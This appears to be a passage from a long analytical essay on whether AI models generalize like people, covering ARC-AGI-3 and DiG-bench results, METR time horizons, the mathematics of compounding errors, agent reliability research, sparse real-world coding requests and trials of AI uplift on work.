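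In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3 was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model must write down anything it will need for its next move. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

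By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra also used an adapter for its perfect score.

The strongest models of late 2026 therefore learn unfamiliar games of this kind with no more experience than people need. Models almost certainly couldn't do this when Sutskever spoke, since the best one scored 0.5% four months later.

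But they use far more computing to do it. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The model also loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes, whereas a teenager who has learned to drive can still drive next month. This kind of continual learning is central to Sutskever's account of people, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it.

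People and models seem to approach the games in partly similar ways. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and compared 144 successful human runs with 119 successful AI agent runs. Some of the agents came from *VISTA* (2026), which gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a store of visual memories. People compared a game to something familiar in 26% of runs, and agents did so in 22%. For example, one person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one agent thought of peg solitaire. Both groups later corrected about three quarters of the false conclusions they had stated.

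People and agents differed more in how precisely they described the rules. In half their runs, people described a rule roughly, for example that an enemy follows the player's path. Agents did so in 14% of theirs, and one recorded an enemy's patrol route as a list of coordinates that repeated every eight moves. A rough rule may be easier to carry over to a new level, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. They also had only successful runs, and people don't say everything they think.

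### Carrying skill over to unfamiliar rules

Small models trained in one environment gained only about 3 points in others, but those experiments had no human baseline. ARC Prize's older benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, allows a comparison with people. In each of its static puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on the same basic ideas about objects and space as the games, so some of the skill should carry over.

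| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 (September) | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8 | 97.72 |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score nearly the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The table exaggerates some of the differences because the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different setups (GPT-6 had an adapter and GPT-5.6 didn't). But it still shows that a high score on one test of novel reasoning can be a poor predictor of the score on another.

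Practice may be part of the reason. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on so many ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not, that the private ones were no longer really new to them. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used ARC's colour codes, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that helped. The games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't, so a model that hadn't memorized any puzzles could still fail at the games.

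*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether players can work out novel rules. Its 70 games use short lines of text, which suit language models better than coloured grids, and players are not told the rules or the goals. In one game, a player learns to build a bridge, then meets a barrier three times as wide as the bridge can span. By experimenting in a separate practice mode, the player can discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length.

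Of the eight models that played all 70 games, Claude Opus 5 did best, winning 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers gave Gemini the rules in plain language, but no hints about strategy, it won 69. So Gemini could plan and carry out the moves, and its difficulty was almost entirely in discovering the rules of a new game. On the levels that both Gemini and people beat, it took about as many steps as they did (46 compared with 49).

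At least one person beat each of the 70 games on a first attempt, but that doesn't show how a typical person would do. Battleday and colleagues recruited players from academic contacts and puzzle communities, and some plays lasted more than an hour. By a similarly generous standard, counting a game as won if any of the eight models won it, the models won 57. They did worst in the two hardest tiers, winning 9 of 20 games, but the researchers had sorted the games into tiers by how hard they were for machines. The tests ended in August 2026 and don't cover GPT-6 Astra or later models.

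Improvements in the software around a model don't always carry over to other tasks either. Prime Agent, an agent product running Opus 5, scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games but did no better than plain Opus 5 on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench. In early tests of ARC-AGI-3, one custom harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

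### The same task in a different form

A person who can work out a hotel bill can usually still do so if the guest has a different name, but models have been less dependable. On GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 set of altered school arithmetic problems, adding irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview by about 17 points. Disguising familiar programs, as described earlier, lowered the scores of four newer models by between 6 and 14 points. A fair comparison would give the same altered tasks to people, who also make mistakes when faced with irrelevant details and confusing names.

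DiG-bench includes a similar case. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's private games. When Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, it beat all five in about as many steps as people took. The five may have been easier than the private games, but the contrast suggests that much of Gemini's trouble came from how the games were presented. People, by contrast, would probably find a moving picture easier to follow than a string of symbols.

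GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on the setup. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and low effort produced a lower score than no reasoning (17.5% compared with 35.2%).

It is debatable whether this counts as inconsistency. Human players don't have to write down every thought they want to remember before each move, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. But ARC Prize thinks a future system with human-level abilities should manage without it. Either way, a change that looks minor to users can decide whether a capable model succeeds.

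### Scores that rise together

Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, and indexes like Epoch AI's rely on this when they combine many benchmarks into one number. If models learned each skill only by practising it, there would be little reason to expect a model that improves at mathematics to improve at hacking too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 100% on the computer security test ExploitBench, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

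This is evidence of a common factor, but that factor might not be generalization. A well-funded school may get good results in both mathematics and music even if neither subject helps with the other. Similarly, a laboratory with more computing power and better data can train its model on every kind of task. To find out whether practice in one skill improves another, researchers have to vary the practice in the first skill and keep the rest of the training fixed, as in the experiments with separate environments.

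The common factor is also far from perfect, since a new model can improve greatly on one test and not at all on average. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra raised the ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard setup from 7.8% to 62.7%, but both models scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Astra was better at long knowledge work and invented fewer facts, but it was worse at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

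A common factor among models also doesn't show how they compare with people. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's index, but both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### What the solved problems show

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a collection of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for decades, so no training set contained the answer.

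This refutes the idea that models can only recall or lightly rearrange what they have seen. Finding a proof that specialists had missed for so long requires combining ideas in a new way, which people normally regard as a sign of deep understanding. Fable 5.2's results on black holes support the same conclusion. On this evidence, the best models generalize further than nearly any person in fields the models know well.

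The same GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI wrote that this had puzzled its staff. In the game cd82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while 8 of 11 human participants finished the whole game. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol beat all six levels of cd82, and its scores on the benchmark roughly tripled. Its poor results were therefore partly a memory problem. The settings can't explain all of it, though, because three times 7.8% is only about 23%, and Astra did much better than that even without the adapter.

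The disagreement is about how far this strength extends beyond mathematics. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed in fields that they know enough about and that provide exact feedback on what is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions. The paper overstates the contrast with people when it says human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field, since someone who has never studied graph theory couldn't prove the conjecture either.

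Astra's later success weakens the first condition, since the private games were meant to require no specialized knowledge. The second condition still fits, because players can see when they have completed a level. Astra may also have practised on similar games. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance. He says the key question is how robust its new ability is, and he expects it to do best where answers can be checked.

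AI agents have done worse at work without such checks. R&D World describes an experiment in which agents worked as independent researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, had trouble using reviewers' comments, and produced papers that reviewers scored as rejects. These failures resemble the lack of judgement Sutskever describes. But the experiment didn't compare the agents with people, and many researchers would also struggle to write an acceptable paper in six days.

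So far, the evidence for broad generalization is strongest in fields where answers can be checked. This may be because training works best there, but it must also be partly because progress there is easier to demonstrate. A machine can confirm a proof within hours, while it may take years to tell whether a business strategy or a research programme was wise. A model could be making real progress in fields where results take years to judge before anyone could show it.

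### Comparing a training run with a life

The answer to Sutskever's question depends heavily on what counts as a person's training. Patel mentioned two proposals, one comparing pre-training to childhood and the other to billions of years of evolution. If pre-training is like childhood, a model needs vastly more examples than a person. If it is like evolution, the fair comparison starts when the model is given a new task, and in ARC-AGI-3 the model then needs about half as many actions as a person. Sutskever sees similarities with both but thinks neither comparison fits well. There is also no agreed way to compare a page of text with an hour of seeing, hearing and touching things.

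The comparison also depends on which people are used as the baseline. ARC-AGI-3 uses the median person who completed a level, DiG-bench uses anyone who won, and Sutskever uses a gifted student. The average ARC-AGI-3 participant failed to finish most games. People overfit too, since coaching raises intelligence test scores but makes them less predictive of other performance. Programmers also break working code, and when maintainers reviewed human patches that their own projects had once merged, they accepted only 68%.

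A task that is new to a person may not be new to a model, whose training covers far more than anyone could learn in a lifetime. The agents that interpreted a new game as peg solitaire or the electronic puzzle Lights Out were drawing on that training. This background makes models look like quick learners when a familiar idea fits, and it makes truly novel tasks hard to find. People also bring prior knowledge, such as how objects fall and collide, which they learn from experience and a model has to learn from text and images.

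The existing tests also last hours at most, while the difference between Sutskever's students appears over their careers. Patel guessed that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes useful after about six months. A closer test would give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months, let both keep what they learned, and count how often each repeated a mistake after being corrected.

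## Explanations other than training: long tasks, missing information and slow adoption

A well-trained agent would still fail some long jobs and misread some vague requests, and it would save little money for a company that hadn't changed its way of working. Part of the gap Sutskever described could therefore exist even if nothing were wrong with the training.

### Small errors over many steps

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. In the earlier example, an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements therefore met them all only about 36% of the time. Results on BOBA-Bench were close to this. Agents completed about 95% of single requests, and 39% of chains got through all 20 requests without a miss or a broken test. The match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because a small change in p changes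 the result a lot. The formula gives 29% if p is 94%, and 44% if p is 96%.

An unnoticed mistake made the next request more likely to fail, so the agents' errors were not independent. The formula can still fit because the 39% includes only chains with no failures. Failures after the first don't lower that figure, though they do matter to whoever has to repair the code.

Some kinds of dependence make long jobs easier than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its jobs and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step jobs because its errors are concentrated in the hard ones. Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent with a 95% success rate per step on every job catches half of its mistakes before they do any harm, its rate rises to 97.5%, and it completes 60% of 20-step jobs.

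Length can also make each step harder. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When researchers placed the same tasks inside a longer history of interaction, success fell below 10%, even though the agents still had the information they needed. Most failures came from agents losing track of the goal and repeating useless actions. An estimate of p from short tasks is therefore too high for long ones.

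Compounding errors can explain why agents that score well on short tasks fail most long ones, but they don't explain the two bugs well. If each short repair had a 95% chance of success, all three would succeed 86% of the time, and an independent error would usually create a new bug rather than bring back the old one.

### Time horizons

METR measures how task length affects an agent's success with what it calls time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. The horizon measures task difficulty, not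 how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, suggested that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The horizons have grown quickly since then. GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

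METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, so few are long enough to test a strong model. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time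 never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon up to 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 12-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

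### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success is 80% when t is about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the 80% figure for GPT-5.

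| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

Both models fall short of the prediction, the newer one by much more. (METR had lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours by March, but a constant failure rate would still predict an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours.) If Opus 4.6 failed at a constant rate, it would complete about 95% of one-hour tasks. On METR's curve, it completes about 80%, so it fails four times as often.

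Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that by Opus 4.5, AI models' success rates fell about as gradually as people's. The trend is noisy, however, and across companies it became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5.

This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant rate of failure would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. A few broken tasks in the suite would also flatten the curve, since no agent can complete them, however short they are.

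A model can do half of the tasks that take an expert more than a day and still fail a fifth of those that take an hour, which is close to what Sutskever found strange. Task length explains part of the gap on long assignments, but it doesn't explain these elementary errors.

### Shorter horizons at work

Time horizons are much shorter on the tasks that AI companies give agents in their own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The best models have about the same success rate on METR tasks that take a working week. The type of task also matters greatly. OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

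Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' figures with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible as given. A ratio of 33 is too large to come only from errors in measuring the human times, but it reflects the combined effect of several differences between benchmark tasks and real ones.

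Real tasks can differ from benchmarks by requiring judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tasks without a checkable answer from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument need not take long, so length is not the main difficulty here either.

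### More capable but not much more reliable

A user who gives an agent the same kind of task every day needs to know whether it will work this time, and an average score doesn't show that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with five attempts at each task. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

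They scored consistency of outcome on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Overall reliability is the average of three scores: consistency (of outcomes, actions and costs), robustness to the changes, and how well the agent's confidence predicted its success. They reported safety separately, because an average would hide rare but disastrous failures.

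Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and very small ones on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some attempts. Their stated confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on the general tasks it became no better a guide to which answers were wrong.

Part of this slow progress comes from the way the researchers define reliability. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it four times out of five is far more useful, yet its consistency score drops from 1 to 0.36. Most models also scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, which left little room for improvement. The study covered only two benchmarks and ended before GPT-6 Astra was released. Inconsistency is still a problem for users, though, even when it comes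 from an agent starting to solve harder tasks.

Inconsistency helps explain why the same model can impress a user and later make a silly mistake. It could also explain why an agent fails to find a patch for both bugs that it could have found on another attempt. But it doesn't explain why the agent's next attempt restores the bug it had just removed.

### What users leave out of their requests

An agent can also fail because the request leaves out information it needs. *RealSWE* compares benchmark tasks with 718 opening requests from real coding sessions. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, with at most a small addition such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse. Most of the benchmark tasks also included details such as steps to reproduce the fault or a description of the correct behaviour.

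To measure the effect, the researchers took 381 of the benchmark tasks and shortened and reworded the descriptions to match real requests. They left the code and the hidden tests unchanged. A full report on the hotel program might say that day guests pay nothing but should pay for one night, and give two dates to enter to see the fault. The realistic version would be something like "day guests get charged 0, fix it".

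All seven models scored 4 to 8 percentage points lower on the realistic versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 42.1% to 36.7%. In relative terms, the models solved 10.3% to 16.2% fewer tasks. Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on requests for new features. The agents took only about 2% more steps on the realistic versions, so they did little extra investigation to make up for the missing information.

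The researchers then tested four of the models by removing one kind of information at a time. Adding the desired behaviour to a bare bug report raised success by 8 points on average, while steps to reproduce the fault and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. For new features, adding the reason for wanting them helped most, raising success by 3.4 points on average. Casual wording did no measurable harm when the information stayed the same. Only 5% of real requests included the desired behaviour or the reason, so many users could get better results by adding a sentence.

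Some of this loss isn't the agent's fault. If the request doesn't say how much day guests should pay, charging them half price is a reasonable guess, but it fails a test that expects the price of one full night. The agents couldn't ask the user questions, as they could in an ordinary chat. A human programmer under the same restriction might fail too, but the study didn't test any. *RealSWE* also didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at working out what a user wants, or may lose just as much.

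Sparse requests make benchmark scores too optimistic, but they can't explain the gap that METR's maintainers found. The agents in that study had the full bug reports, and maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. In the two-bug story, a vague first complaint could explain the second bug, because an agent that doesn't know the rule for longer stays might add a night to every bill. But by the time the agent brings back the first bug, the user has described both bugs, so the information it needs is in the chat.

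### What a new employee learns on the job

A programmer who has worked at the hotel for six months knows many things that no request mentions. The accountant's reports depend on the old invoice format. One of the tests is out of date, and everyone ignores it. Someone tried rounding up part-days last year, and a tour operator complained. When the manager asks for something "quick", that means before the weekend. The programmer picked all this up from meetings, mistakes and other people's corrections, and much of it isn't written down.

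An agent that starts afresh has only the request, the files and whatever notes someone has prepared. When METR explains its time horizons, it therefore compares a two-hour task in its suite to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. So a horizon of one working week means roughly a week of a newcomer's work. An experienced employee might do the same job much faster, and would also know when it wasn't worth doing.

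Larger context windows, which let a model read more text at once, don't solve this by themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) distinguishes context length from long-term memory, which is whether information remains available in later sessions. A model can read an entire code base and still begin every session with no record of the previous one. Notes from earlier sessions help, but somebody has to recognise what will matter later and write it down, and the agent has to use it.

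Better information wouldn't close the whole gap on large jobs. In the simulated software company, GPT-6 Astra passed many more tests when it received every requirement in writing, but it didn't complete more assignments. However, the experiment supplied only the facts relevant to the assignment at hand, so it didn't test what an agent would gain from months of practice and correction in the same company.

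Lack of memory can lead an agent to undo its own earlier work in a new session, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in BOBA-Bench, but it can't explain why a model goes back and forth within one short chat.

### From capable agents to economic impact

Sutskever and Patel also discussed why such capable models had so little effect on the economy. An agent might fail at the work, its successes might not save much time, or companies might not have reorganized around it yet. Trials with individual workers can separate the first two explanations from slow adoption by companies, because the workers already have the tool.

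METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. The developers were free to use the tools as they liked, so slow adoption by companies can't explain the result. Their knowledge of the projects probably explains some of the slowdown, because the AI lacked that knowledge and the developers had to check its work.

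That result comes from the tools of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a longer replication. An update in February 2026 suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the evidence weak, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI, and those still willing to were no longer typical.

METR has since compared two models in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covered a single task with a clear measure of success, and it didn't compare either group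 with people working without AI.

A large speed-up on one kind of task can have a modest effect on a whole job, because the other tasks take as long as before. If the faster tasks took up 40% of a researcher's week, doing them 1.8 times as fast reduces the total by about 18% (0.4 − 0.4/1.8 ≈ 0.18). Similarly, an agent may repair the hotel's billing program in ten minutes, but if the manager approves changes once a month, guests will get wrong bills until the next approval.

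The time it takes to check an agent's work also affects whether it is worth using. Suppose a repair takes a programmer an hour, and an agent gets 80% of repairs right. If the programmer can check each repair in 15 minutes and redo the bad ones, the average repair takes 27 minutes of the programmer's time (15 + 0.2 × 60). If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 57 minutes, and the agent saves only three minutes per repair. Delaying adoption is sensible in the second case. Progress in reliability could therefore matter more to the economy than further progress in average scores. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but isn't fit to work alone.

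AI companies provide a rough test of whether slow adoption is the main obstacle, because they have every reason to adopt the technology early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI thought this was speeding up research, but by less than the increases in code and experiments might suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted alone.

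Slow adoption therefore can't be the whole explanation. If it were, agents would already perform as well for heavy users as their benchmark scores suggest. Hong's trial at Epoch AI also supports this conclusion, since none of the six models met the standard for an employee even when the institute had set up the tasks for them. But one AI company and one research institute are not typical of the economy, and neither case shows how much an ordinary firm could gain by reorganizing around existing agents.

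Slow adoption does not explain the two bugs, because the user in that story has already adopted the tool and is getting the wrong program back.
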